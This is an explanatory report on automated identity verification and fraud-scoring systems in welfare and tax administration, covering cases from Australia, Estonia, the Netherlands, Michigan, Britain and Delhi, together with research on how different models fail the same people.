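Centrelink and the Australian tax office let callers prove who they are with a "voiceprint", a recording the system compares with their speech. To enrol with Centrelink, a caller repeats the phrase "In Australia, my voice identifies me" three times, according to Services Australia's *Create your voiceprint*.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 523* records that in 2023 a Guardian Australia journalist got into his own Centrelink account using his customer reference number and an AI copy he had made of his voice. By then 3.8 million Centrelink customers and more than 7.1 million tax office customers had used voiceprints, according to Cyber Daily's *Free voice AI can be used for Centrelink fraud*. Biometric Update's *AI tools make layering technologies a requirement for voice authentication* noted that Services Australia had said the system included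 liveness detection.

Nobody lost money in this test, and a single success by one person cannot establish an error rate. A thief would also have needed the victim's reference number. Still, the test showed that a matching voice did not guarantee a live caller, and voice generation has improved greatly since. US policy, set out by Temoshok and colleagues, now bars voice comparison from authentication altogether.

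### Estonia: one flaw in 800,000 cards

On 30 August 2017, researchers told Estonia's Information System Authority (RIA) about a possible weakness in the chips of identity cards issued since October 2014. Estonians use these cards to identify themselves online. Six days later, the authority made the warning public in *Possible Security Vulnerability Detected in the Estonian ID-card Chip* (2017) and called the risk theoretical. The case involved no AI and, as far as anyone knows, no victims.

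The flaw affected about 800,000 cards in a country of 1.3 million people. When the researchers released a summary of their work that autumn, officials saw no reason to suspend the cards and planned to start updating them in November, according to RIA's *Study Summary Reveals No New Information Regarding ID Card*. The officials changed their minds after Czech researchers published the details. On 3 November the police and border guard suspended the certificates that let 760,000 of the cards work online.

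So a defect that could have let impostors in led to a deliberate outage instead, much as the DWP's intruder did in 2026. RIA had prepared a software update that people could install at home with a card reader. Cardholders updated about 330,000 cards in the first month, according to RIA's *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis* (2017), but about 430,000 others still did not work online. Many of their holders may not have minded. RIA's *The majority of electronically used ID-cards were renewed* (2018) indicates that most of the cards people used online were back in service by the time the government revoked the rest. The cards stayed valid as physical identity and travel documents throughout.

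The German company Infineon had made the chips, and identity documents in ten other places, including Spain, Brazil and Malaysia, contained chips with the same flaw. RIA's *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* attributes Estonia's easier recovery to its ability to update cards remotely and to suspend certificates where other countries had to revoke them. A suspended card can be used again after a repair.

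The chips had passed official certification under international standards, but the certifiers missed the flaw. Certification covers only the weaknesses that someone thought to test for, and that limit matters just as much for liveness checks.

### Measuring attack detection

Testers of liveness checks follow an international standard, ISO/IEC 30107-3, which defines separate rates for the two errors. "Bona fide" is its term for a genuine person.

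attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) = attacks accepted as genuine ÷ all attacks of that type

bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) = genuine people refused as attacks ÷ all genuine people

The two rates trade off against each other, as a matcher's errors do when its threshold moves. The impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR) covers the whole system and is the share of attacks that pass both the liveness check and the matcher.

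The US Department of Homeland Security recently tested 18 liveness checks, six that ask the user to do something and 12 that just analyse the picture. Only one of those 12 met the security threshold, while eight met the threshold for refusals of genuine people, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*. Most of the 12 evidently accept fakes too often, though they rarely refuse genuine users.

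These rates apply to a single attempt. NIST's limit for the whole system is an IAPAR below 7%. If each attempt had a 7% chance of success and ten attempts were independent, an attacker would get through at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.93¹⁰, or about 52%. Real attempts aren't independent, since a copy that failed once will probably fail again, so the true probability should be lower. The added risk from repeated attempts still explains why Temoshok and colleagues cap failed attempts and never allow a face or a fingerprint as the only authentication factor.

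The standard has a larger gap, because it covers copies shown to a sensor but not injected video, as Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not All Challenges Are Equal*. A vendor can truthfully advertise an excellent score under ISO/IEC 30107-3 for a product that has never been tested against a generated video. Two European specifications, CEN/TS 18099 and ETSI TS 119 461, do address injection, according to *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (2026). In July 2026 the Kantara Initiative, which certifies identity services against NIST's guidelines, added injection to its criteria, as Biometric Update reported in *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*.

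Firc and colleagues, at Brno University of Technology, tested a defence against faces generated live during a video session. Six volunteers took part in 108 sessions, 36 as themselves and 72 using a generated version of somebody else's face. The system asked them to make random gestures while software checked for signs of forgery. The system accepted 2.8% of the attacks and rejected 11.1% of the genuine sessions.

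The software let through two of 72 attacks and turned away four of 36 genuine sessions. With so few sessions, the true refusal rate could plausibly be between 3% and 26%, and the volunteers were all from one broad ethnic group. The study is encouraging evidence that software can still catch live forgeries, but even a 3% refusal rate would turn away many genuine users of a national gateway.

### What the US guidelines require

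NIST's guidelines, SP 800-63-4, took their current form in July 2025. The identity proofing volume sets limits for each automated step of a remote check:

| Step | Wrongly accepted | Genuine people wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|
| Document check | At most 10% of forged documents | At most 10% |
| Face or fingerprint match | At most 1 in 10,000 impostors | At most 1 in 100 |
| Liveness check | Under 7% of attacks, counted after matching | No limit |

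The limit on refusals of genuine applicants at the matching step of identity proofing is 1%, so a gateway that refuses one in twenty does not comply. *Position*, the paper on age-estimation software, gives the limit as 5%, but that figure comes from the volume on authentication, where it is only a recommendation.

The limits for document checks are loose because the checks perform poorly. In the Homeland Security tests, one of seven products met the security target and a different one met the target for refusals, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*. The limits apply to software that inspects a picture of a document, not to cryptographic checks such as reading a passport chip, which are much harder to fool but don't help people without a passport.

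If errors at the document and matching steps are independent, a gateway can refuse 1 − (0.90 × 0.99), or about 11%, of genuine applicants at those steps and still comply. This figure excludes refusals at the liveness check.

To counter generated media, NIST requires operators to use technical controls that increase confidence that a picture comes from a real camera, and to analyse everything applicants submit for signs of forgery. It recommends that people review the software's decisions. In a video call, the employee must ask the applicant to make unpredictable movements. NIST sets no maximum error rate for these measures, presumably because nobody yet knows what rate is achievable against future generators.

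Several other rules bear directly on the cases above:

- Operators must notify a person at a validated address after proofing in their name, and explain how to dispute it. A victim in Brazil could have learned of the fraud within days.
- They must have a way to tell the services that rely on them about suspected and confirmed fraud. Without one, a department that catches an impostor may close one account while he goes on using the rest.
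- They must offer redress that is easy to find, including for people whose accounts thieves have taken over.
- For authentication, they must always offer an alternative to biometrics.

India, Brazil and Australia are not bound by these rules, and the US agencies that are bound can document deviations and use other safeguards instead.

### How stricter checks refuse more genuine people

In the Homeland Security tests, one product accepted none of the attacks but refused 6% of genuine people, while another accepted 1.7% of attacks and refused fewer than 0.5% of genuine people. If the invented country with 40 million adults faced 100,000 similar attacks, the stricter product would stop them all but refuse about 2.4 million genuine people at the first attempt. The more lenient one would admit about 1,700 impostors and refuse fewer than 200,000 genuine people.

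Choosing the strict product therefore means about 2.2 million more refusals to stop 1,700 impostors, or some 1,300 refusals for each impostor. If each impostor claimed the Australian average of A$37,000, the 1,700 would claim A$63 million, or about A$29 for each extra refusal. Unless most of the people refused get through on a second try, a government could easily spend more than that on phone calls and appointments to resolve each refusal. Some people will also give up and never claim what they are owed. If the impostors could reach five services instead of one, the potential losses would be much larger, so a shared gateway pushes its operator towards the strict product.

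The trade-off is not always this stark. The lenient product in this comparison did better than most of its rivals on both errors, and a gateway with a poor liveness check could reduce both by switching to a better one. In an earlier round of the tests, one product accepted no attacks and missed the usability target on only one of three phones, while a rival that also accepted none missed it on all three, according to Biometric Update's *ID R&D reveals top passive biometric PAD scores in DHS evaluation*.

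The extra refusals don't fall evenly. ID R&D, which made the better product, said that most of the checks that ask users to perform an action refused older people significantly more often. The company sells checks that require no action, so it has an interest in saying this, but the finding is plausible because older people can find it hard to follow instructions on a phone. Howard and colleagues found that poor light at home adds to the problem. An operator who tightens the check after a wave of deepfakes will therefore turn away more older people in poorly lit homes, and each of these refusals may count as a prevented attack in the fraud statistics.

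## Eligibility and fraud-scoring models used across tax, housing and welfare

Ruth can pass every identity check and still lose her help with the rent, because an eligibility model may wrongly decide she doesn't qualify or, later, flag her for fraud. She may not find out about a mistake for years, and may then be billed for money she has already spent.

### From a housing claim to a debt notice

The process starts with the data the department holds for Ruth's claim, which might include the income she declared, the wages her employer reported to the tax office, her rent and the number of people in her flat. Some of this comes from other departments' records, so an error in her tax file can affect a housing decision before anyone has looked at the claim.

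The system then turns the data into a score. A simple rule applies a formula written by an official, such as "flag anyone whose employer reports more than she declared". A learned model gets its weights from past cases. Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, describes one that Amsterdam built for welfare applications. It used 15 facts about each applicant to predict whether an application was worth investigating. The 15 did not include gender or ethnic background, but the designers knew that some could stand in for these, as a postcode can. Amsterdam dropped the model after a pilot.

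The department then compares the score with a threshold, which often depends as much on how many investigators it employs as on any view about fairness. If Ruth's score is above the threshold, the department acts by phoning her, asking for payslips, suspending her payments or sending her a debt notice. The same score may lead to any of these actions, but a mistaken phone call takes ten minutes of her time, while a mistaken suspension could make her lose the flat.

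Models trained on past cases have an extra problem because officials only know the truth about the cases they checked. Suppose 5% of applicants make mistakes in each of two groups of 10,000. Officials check 1,000 people in the first group and find 50 mistakes, and check 4,000 in the second and find 200. If the developers count every unchecked application as correct, the second group appears to make four times as many mistakes. Investigators using the model will then check that group more often and find more mistakes there.

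### Why most of the people flagged can be innocent

Suppose the invented country from the earlier examples has a million housing claims, of which 10,000 (1%) are fraudulent. A model scores every claim, and the department considers two thresholds.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Share of fraudulent claims flagged | 80% | 50% |
| Share of honest claims flagged | 5% | 1% |
| Fraudulent claims flagged | 8,000 | 5,000 |
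| Honest claims flagged | 49,500 | 9,900 |
| Honest people among those flagged | 86% | 66% |

At the lower threshold the model is right about 95% of honest claimants, which sounds good, and yet six out of seven people it flags have done nothing wrong. There are 99 honest claims for every fraudulent one, so a small error rate among the honest outweighs a high success rate among the fraudsters. In general, if b is the share of claims that are fraudulent, s the share of those that the model flags, and f the share of honest claims that it flags:

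share of flagged claims that are fraudulent = bs ÷ (bs + (1 − b)f)

If 10% of claims were fraudulent, the same model at the lower threshold would be right about 64% of the people it flagged. So if a department tests a model on a group where fraud is common and then applies it to everybody, the model will be right about a much smaller share of the people it flags.

One Danish model uses nationality, among other data, to look for people who have moved abroad while still drawing benefits. Amnesty International reported that 90% of the cases the model opened turned out not to be fraud, according to Fortune (2024). The model could still be better than random selection, since investigators who picked names at random would be wrong 99% of the time if 1% of recipients had moved. But because the score depends partly on nationality, foreign citizens probably face more than their share of the mistaken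 investigations.

A department can use a list of people flagged for possible fraud even if most of them are innocent, as long as everyone who handles the list knows this. Problems start when the next official to receive it treats a flag as a finding of fraud.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

One Dutch agency, Dienst Toeslagen, pays allowances for childcare, rent and health insurance. It will pay out about €22 billion in 2026, and more than 6 million households rely on it, according to Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter from the junior finance minister to parliament. During the childcare benefits scandal, the agency was a directorate of the tax office, so the organisation that accused a parent of childcare allowance fraud also paid her rent allowance and collected her taxes.

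The Dutch tax office used a learned model to choose childcare claims for checking. The model used a few dozen indicators, including second nationality, and learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications, according to *Greetings from The Netherlands*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A civil servant then reviewed each high-scoring case by hand. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) found that the reviewers got no information about why a score was high. A reviewer who doesn't know the reason can't tell whether it is a bad one. She can only search the file for mistakes, and a year of childcare invoices may well contain one.

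Until 2019, the law made small mistakes ruinous for parents. If they could not document a small part of their costs, the tax office would reclaim the whole year's allowance, often tens of thousands of euros. Under a milder law, the same model would have led mostly to minor corrections. Officials also investigated whole childcare agencies on their own initiative, so the number of victims can't be used as a count of the model's errors.

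The tax office stopped using the model in July 2020, according to Ministerie van Financiën (2021). The Dutch data protection authority decided that the way the tax office had processed nationality was illegal and discriminatory, and fined the finance minister €2.75 million (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Besluit tot boeteoplegging*, 2021).

### The fraud list and where it went

The tax office also kept a register of suspicions called the Fraude Signalering Voorziening, or FSV, from late 2013 to early 2020. It listed about 270,000 people, according to the Associated Press (2022). Staff typed in tips, information requests and suspicions that other staff could look up. The register was not a model and gave nobody a score.

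The accountancy firm PwC studied the 9,084 people whom the allowances directorate entered in FSV between 2014 and 2019 by examining 450 files and extrapolating the results. Its figures, published in the draft summary *Onderzoek effecten FSV Toeslagen* (2021), are provisional.

| What happened | People |
|---|---|
| Staff ticked a box that sent any debt to a special collection team | 4,108 |
| The collection department refused a payment plan or debt settlement after that tick | about 1,000 |
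| Officials put the person on a watch list, for 4.8 years on average | 4,343 |
| The person stayed on the watch list after officials had found the allowance lawful | about 400 |
| Officials stopped payments on the day of the entry, with no investigation on file | about 250 |
| The person sent in evidence and never got a reply | about 900 |
| Staff deleted the entry | 21 |

The tick box is the clearest documented case of two offices reading the same flag differently. The allowances staff used it to mark possible fraud, but the collection department treated it as proof of fraud and refused to let people repay according to their means. Those people had to clear the debt within 24 monthly instalments, whatever they earned. PwC could not prove that the tick caused each of the 1,000 refusals, but thought it had probably caused several.

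One point in the list's favour is that officials concluded that 64% of the 9,084 had received money unlawfully, against 13% who had received it lawfully. No conclusion was on file for the rest. A hit rate of 64% would be far better than either threshold in the table of housing claims. However, about 4,000 of the roughly 5,800 unlawful findings had no report explaining how the official had reached them, and PwC did not check whether they were right. Some of these people surely owed money, but the number is unknown.

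About 4,500 tax office employees could read the list in its early years. PwC's researchers also found more than 25 local copies on the directorate's drives after the directorate told them it had cleaned the drives.

Staff also sent information from the list to outsiders. PwC's *Onderzoek Gegevensdeling met Derden* (2022) found 536 cases of this in a search of some 300,000 emails from 18 shared mailboxes. About 90% went to public bodies, including the agencies that pay unemployment benefits and state pensions, municipalities, and the police and prosecutors. But 93% of the roughly 12,000 people whose information was sent were in files attached to just four emails. Three of those emails went to consultancies that were probably working for the tax office, and the fourth went to an employee's private account.

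The evidence that the list spread suspicion from one programme to another is therefore strong inside the tax office but thinner outside it, because PwC could not establish what outside bodies did with the information they received. A municipality that learned of a fraud entry might have refused the person's welfare claim or ignored the email. The 18 mailboxes were also only the ones with the highest risk. In Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022), the junior minister estimated that another 80 mailboxes would add about 4,000 people.

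In April 2022 the regulator fined the tax office €3.7 million for the list. The largest part, €1 million, was for having no legal basis, and €750,000 was for information that was wrong or out of date (European Data Protection Board, *Tax Administration fined for fraud ‘black list’*, 2022). The government later asked the organisations known to have received data from the list to delete it, according to ministerial answers to the lower house of parliament (Tweede Kamer, 2023).

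### What the Dutch repair has cost

The government has recognised 43,753 parents as victims. By the end of 2025 it had spent about €6.9 billion on redress, and it expects to spend €11.6 billion in total, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026). The two fines together are less than a thousandth of that total. Recognised parents receive at least €30,000, and the average after a full assessment is about €40,400.

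The repair operation has also made screening errors. It gave each application a quick first test, then a full assessment. The first test turned down 14,805 parents whom the full assessment then recognised as victims, about a third of all recognised victims. Had the first test been final, they would have received nothing. Courts have set the operation a deadline for deciding a case 17,937 times, and it missed 14,083 of those deadlines.

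Compensation is still running late. The foundation that handles many of the claims for extra damages was completing about 300 a month in September 2026 but needed to complete at least 675 to meet the government's target of the end of 2027, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). In a ruling published on 25 November 2026, a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of an affected parent, which may increase the bill. Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti asked the junior finance minister about the ruling eight days later in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (2026).

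The Dutch tax office still uses algorithms to pick tax returns for checking, and the regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, has questioned whether many of them are legal. The tax office considers that conclusion exaggerated, according to *How the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens became a consultant to the Internal Revenue Service* (2025), an article by the campaign group Bits of Freedom whose translated title refers to the Dutch tax office. At the regulator's urgent request, the office produced a plan for testing them by 1 December 2025. The regulator gave its assessment of the plan in February 2026 in *Beoordeling Plan van Aanpak*.

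Part of the legal argument is whether choosing someone for a check counts as a decision. European data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In 2023 the EU's highest court held that a credit score can count as such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it. The Dutch state's lawyers have advised the finance ministry that automated selection for checks probably can too.

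### Australia: a correct tax record and a wrong sum

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, did not use machine learning. It compared the income people had declared to Centrelink, the welfare agency, with the yearly income in their tax records. If the two figures differed and the person did not clear up the difference, it spread the yearly income evenly across the year.

A student might earn A$1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, lose her job, and then claim benefits for the other 13 with no earnings. She declares her income correctly, and her tax record correctly shows A$13,000. The system spreads that total over 26 fortnights, which makes A$500 in each, so it treats A$6,500 as undeclared income from her time on benefits and sends her a debt notice. This averaging gives the right result for people with steady wages but the wrong one for people who move in and out of work,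 who most often need a few months of benefits.

Robodebt treated a person's annual income as if it had been earned evenly across the year. The tax office needs income by the year, but Centrelink needs it by the fortnight, so more accurate tax data would not have fixed the error. The scheme also reversed the burden of proof. Centrelink staff had usually asked employers about discrepancies, but under Robodebt recipients had to find payslips that might be several years old.

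The government raised about A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts against some 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million, in some cases by taking people's tax refunds. All of the debts were unlawful because averaging could not prove that a person owed money. Some of these people may have owed something, but the scheme could not identify them.

In November 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt calculated this way was invalid. It agreed to refund the money and cancel the remaining debts, and a court approved the settlement in 2021. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme had been neither fair nor legal. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million.

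### Michigan: an accusation with no accuser

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency let a computer system called MiDAS decide that people had committed fraud. MiDAS also used fixed rules and spread earnings evenly, dividing an employer's quarterly wage report across the weeks of the quarter. If the result disagreed with what a claimant had reported, the system sent her a questionnaire, often to an online account she had stopped using when she found work. If she did not answer in time, it recorded fraud. She then owed the benefits plus a penalty of up to four times their value, and the state could take the money from her wages and tax refunds.

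The state later reviewed its decisions and found that 85% of the 40,195 the system had made with no human involvement were wrong, as were 44% of the 22,589 in which staff had taken some part. Staff involvement may not explain all of that difference, since the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, and with 44% of decisions still wrong, it was a weak safeguard.

Michigan's MiDAS system went straight from a discrepancy to a penalty, with no investigator checking the flag first. In the housing example, 86% of flagged people are honest, which is tolerable because an investigator can phone them and find that out. In 2022 the state agreed to pay US$20 million to settle a class action, nine years after the first accusations. For people who had gone bankrupt in the meantime, a share of that sum was unlikely to restore what they had lost.

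### Britain: scores for housing benefit

Housing benefit helps tenants on low incomes with their rent. Councils administer it and the DWP pays for it, and both have used scores.

From 2011 the department let councils sort new claims by risk and ask for more proof from people with high scores. Many councils bought their scoring models from a few private companies. Big Brother Watch, a campaign group, estimated in 2021 that councils were scoring about 540,000 applicants this way. Councils that buy the same model share its errors, even though each signed its own contract and looks independent. If the model treats some harmless circumstance as suspicious, a tenant in that circumstance will face extra questions in every council that uses it, so moving between them won't help her.

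The department later built its own model to pick existing claims for review, and required councils to carry out the reviews. The model predicts which claims are likely to be wrong, using facts such as the claimant's age and number of children. A pilot had suggested that 64% of the selected claims would need correcting, but over three years about a third did. More than 200,000 people had a correct claim reviewed, according to figures that Big Brother Watch obtained and published in 2024.

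The harm to each of them was much smaller than in Michigan or the Netherlands. Claimants under review have to gather bank statements and rent papers, but their payments normally continue in the meantime. A one-in-three hit rate might be acceptable for finding mistakes, including some that disadvantage the claimant. The fall from 64% in the pilot to about a third is more worrying, because the pilot was presumably part of the case for the scheme.

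A law passed in December 2025 widened Britain's checks by letting the DWP require banks to report accounts that receive certain benefits and appear to break their conditions, for example by holding too much in savings. This is again a simple rule, applied to a new shared record. It could flag a woman who looks after her late mother's money for a month, and how much trouble that causes her will depend on whether an official asks her about it before anyone stops a payment.

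### Delhi's single record of beneficiaries

Delhi's government plans to put the details of everyone who receives its welfare schemes on one platform, the Unified Citizen Data Platform, partly to find people who are claiming twice. In November 2026 it issued a notification letting its IT department use Aadhaar authentication for the platform. The check is voluntary, according to Business Standard's *Delhi govt notifies Aadhaar authentication for Unified Data Platform* (2026). Officials must ask for consent and tell people that they can show a voter card, passport or other photo ID instead, and nobody may lose a service because they refuse the check or cannot pass it. The platform should go live in April 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *Unified data hub to streamline welfare delivery to launch in April 2027* (2026).

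On paper, these terms are better than those of most identity schemes described earlier, but they cover the platform, and individual schemes have their own rules. A month earlier, the same government had made proof of Aadhaar mandatory for its electricity subsidy, as Hindustan Times' *Aadhaar proof mandatory for Delhi power subsidy beneficiaries* (2026) reported.

A voluntary identity check also doesn't correct a wrong record. Delhi is considering a central database of families too, with a way to record births, deaths, marriages and changes of address, according to Hindustan Times' *Member details, Aadhaar link likely* (2026). If it still listed a woman's husband and his wages a year after he left, every scheme that reads the record could refuse her in the same month. One correction would also restore her access to them all, if somebody had the power and time to make it.

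The Dutch list, with 21 deletions among 9,084 people, is a warning on that point. Delhi has chosen to let departments store Aadhaar numbers in a common vault run by the IT department but not delete them, according to The Pioneer's *Delhi to roll out Aadhaar Data Vault system* (2026). The vault holds identity numbers, not judgements about who qualifies, so the comparison is limited. But a department that uses the vault is responsible for any lapse, even though it cannot delete what it stored.

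### Assistants that answer questions about benefits

Governments have also begun to put general-purpose AI models, the kind behind commercial chatbots, between the public and their services. Britain's Government Digital Service began testing GOV.UK Chat in 2023. It answers questions using guidance from the government's website and does not decide claims. After the first trial, the service reported that most users found the answers useful but that their accuracy fell short of the standard needed for a government site. In January 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced that it would help the government build a more active assistant, starting with jobseekers. The assistant was to advise people and guide them to training and support, while the department continued to make decisions about benefits.

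An assistant with no power to refuse anyone can still cause an exclusion error. If it wrongly tells a tenant that people with her income cannot get help with rent, she may never apply. She then has no refusal letter and no decision to appeal, and she does not appear in the statistics on refused claims. A scoring model at least leaves a list of the people it flagged, which allowed Michigan to go back and count the errors.

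A factual mistake by New York City's MyCity chatbot, which the city launched in 2023 to help business owners, could have affected tenants. When journalists at The Markup tested the chatbot in 2024, it told them that landlords did not have to accept tenants who pay with housing vouchers, although city law requires them to. The city warned on the chatbot's page that answers might be wrong and told users not to treat them as legal advice. If a landlord had relied on the chatbot's answer to turn away a tenant, she could have complained, but only if she knew the law.

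## Measuring whether different systems fail the same people

A tenant whom one system wrongly turns away may still get help if a second system judges her correctly. The systems' separate error rates do not show how often that happens. In the US government's test of identity products, the best of the five refused 10.5% of genuine people and the next best refused 14.3%. If the invented country of 40 million adults bought both and let anyone who failed the first try the second, the number of people refused by both could be anywhere from zero to 4.2 million, depending on how far the refusals overlap. If the products failed independently, it would be about 600,000. Every volunteer in the test tried all five products, so researchers could calculate the actual overlap from its records.

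### Joint failure

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) considers people who can ask several firms for the same thing, such as a loan, when each firm uses a trained model to decide. The paper uses the term conjunctive error for when every model gets the same person wrong. A plainer name for this is joint failure.

Let q be the probability that a model trained on a random sample of data misjudges Ruth. If k services use k models, each trained on its own independent sample, then:

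probability that all k misjudge her = q × q × … × q = qᵏ

If all k services use the same model, the probability that they all wrongly refuse Ruth is q, because either all of them make the mistake or none do. If q is 10% and there are three services, her chance of three wrong refusals is 0.1% with independent models and 10% with a shared one. The exponent is the number of independent models, not services, so if five services use only two independent models, the chance that all five wrongly refuse her is q², or 1%.

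An agency can't observe one person's probability of being wrongly refused, but it can send a large group of genuine people through two systems and measure the share that both refuse. That share will usually exceed the product of the two average error rates, even if the systems have nothing in common, because some people are harder to judge than others. The same thing happens when people make repeated attempts at one matcher.

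### Observed failures against expected failures

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, measure the excess with a ratio:

ratio = share of people whom every system fails ÷ (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₖ)

Here q₁ to qₖ are the systems' average failure rates. A ratio of 1 means the failures coincide as often as they would by chance, and a higher ratio means they are correlated.

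Suppose two checks each refuse 10% of genuine people, and 4% fail both. If the failures were independent, 1% would fail both, so the ratio of the observed rate to the expected rate is 4. The figure that matters most to someone refused by the first check is the share of such people whom the second also refuses. It equals the ratio multiplied by the second check's failure rate, so here it is 40%.

The ratio can be misleading without that last step. If two checks each refuse 1% of people and 0.1% fail both, the ratio is 10, but the second check admits nine out of ten people whom the first refused. If two identical checks each refuse half of all people, the ratio is only 2, but the second check admits nobody whom the first refused.

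Bommasani and colleagues (2022) used the ratio to test whether systems that share components fail the same people more often. They trained groups of models on German credit records and US census data, for instance to predict whether a person had a job or health insurance. They compared groups in which all the models learned from the same people's records with groups in which each model learned from a separate sample drawn from the same source. Sharing records generally produced a higher ratio, with some exceptions. Error rates were almost the same in both arrangements, so a buyer who compared only accuracy would have missed the difference.

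In the census experiments, the ratio was close to 1 when the researchers calculated it from racial groups' failure rates, and higher when they calculated it from individuals' failures. An agency that checks only whether groups have similar refusal rates could therefore miss people whom every system refuses.

Sharing a model had less predictable effects. The team compared models trained from scratch on photographs of celebrities with models built on CLIP, a large model already trained on a much wider range of images. Failures overlapped most among the models trained from scratch, although the team had expected the shared starting point to increase overlap. They suspect that CLIP's broader training kept the later models from picking up quirks of the celebrity photographs. All of these experiments were done in the laboratory on standard datasets, and nobody depended on the results.

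### Commercial systems from 2020 to 2022

Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, applied the same idea to commercial products. They used an audit that had sent 11 datasets to systems from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and others each year from 2020 to 2022. For each task, such as recognising spoken commands or telling whether a review is positive, the audit covered three rival systems.

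The table shows five of the 11 datasets. The error rates and observed joint failures come from Toups and colleagues, and the other columns are calculated from these.

| Dataset | Errors of the three systems | All three wrong, if independent | All three wrong, observed | Ratio | Best system's errors that both rivals shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facial expressions (AFNET) | 28%, 32%, 36% | 3.2% | 17.8% | 5.6 | 64% |
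| Spoken commands (DIGIT) | 22%, 26%, 47% | 2.7% | 12.9% | 4.9 | 59% |
| Spoken commands (AMNIST) | 1.5%, 1.5%, 4.3% | 0.001% | 0.2% | about 200 | 13% |
| Reviews (WAIMAI) | 11%, 15%, 18% | 0.3% | 6.5% | 22 | 59% |
| Reviews (IMDB) | 14%, 22%, 48% | 1.4% | 4.3% | 3.0 | 32% |

Joint failure was more common than chance would predict on all 11 datasets. On most of them, both rivals also failed on about half of the best system's errors, so a user it failed had roughly an even chance of finding help elsewhere. AMNIST has by far the highest ratio in the table, but a user whom the best system failed there could usually have got help from another.

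The systems improved over the three years, but mostly did not help the people all of them failed. When a system got better, only about 10% of its improvement came on cases that both rivals also got wrong, although such cases made up 27% of the errors it could have corrected. Amazon's review classifier cut its error rate on the WAIMAI dataset by 2.5 percentage points in a year. It corrected its errors on 78 reviews that both rivals had misclassified, but began to misclassify 78 others that both rivals got wrong, so the number of reviews that all three got wrong did not change.

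Some of the overlap in failures comes from hard cases. In one set of face images, each labelled by ten people, the three systems failed together more often on pictures that the labellers disagreed about. But they also failed together on some pictures that the labellers found easy.

People share errors too. Toups and colleagues compared two models that classify skin lesions with two board-certified dermatologists, using 656 images with diagnoses confirmed by biopsy. The dermatologists' results coincided more than the models' did. The models failed together 8.2 percentage points more often than chance would predict on the darkest skin and 1.5 points less often on the lightest, while the dermatologists' overlap did not vary significantly with skin tone. A second opinion from a person may therefore be less independent than it looks, but a person's errors can affect different patients than a model's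 do.

The commercial systems in this audit are now several generations old, so their error rates are mainly of historical interest. Two later studies give a better idea of how often people are left with no system that works for them.

*Monoculture or Multiplicity* (Gorecki and Hardt, 2025) tested 50 language models on six prediction tasks. The models were similar, but they rarely all failed the same person. Even a single model's predictions changed somewhat when its instructions were reworded. This variation gives someone who was refused another chance, but it also means that the first refusal depended partly on the wording.

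### Job applicants who met the same vendor repeatedly

The best evidence from decisions about real people comes from hiring. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana et al., 2026) uses records from pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants for 156 employers, covering 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people between December 2018 and December 2022. Applicants played online games meant to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks, and a model for each position then either recommended or rejected them. The models rejected about 42% of applications on average, and employers seldom considered those further.

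Among people who applied to four positions, 10% were not recommended for any of them. If every position had the average rejection rate and the decisions were independent, about 3% would have been rejected from all four. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% were rejected from all ten, compared with about 1 in 6,000 under the same rough assumptions.

For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. The share of applicants whom every company ignored was almost exactly what independent decisions would produce. The team concludes that the excess in the pymetrics data may be distinctive to having one vendor assess everybody.

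That comparison is weaker than it looks because the experimenters wrote the invented applications to be equally appealing, so no applicant was much harder to place than another. Real applicants differ, and some would be rejected more often than chance predicts even by employers with nothing in common. The experiment is still useful evidence that large employers don't all dislike the same names and backgrounds to the same degree.

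The pymetrics process had an obvious shared component in any case, because an applicant's game results stayed on file for 330 days and were reused for each new position. If someone played badly in March, perhaps because she was ill, every pymetrics employer she applied to until the following winter received those results. Similarly, each matcher would use Ruth's same nine-year-old passport photograph.

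Because the models were still available, the researchers could also test what would have happened if people had applied everywhere. They ran 939 applicants through 495 models, and every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52. When the researchers assumed a more realistic range of applications, people had to try 25 models before fewer than 1 in 1,000 got no recommendation. If the models had made independent decisions, ten would have been enough. A job seeker can perhaps send 25 applications, but someone claiming housing help has only one or two systems to apply through.

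### Language models that make the same mistakes

A department might use one language model to read claims and a second to check the first. The check is useful only when the second model is right about cases the first gets wrong.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often different models make the same mistake. It compared pairs of models on thousands of multiple-choice questions, counting only the questions both had got wrong. On one set, with 71 models and four possible answers per question, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers. On another set, with 349 models and usually ten possible answers, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

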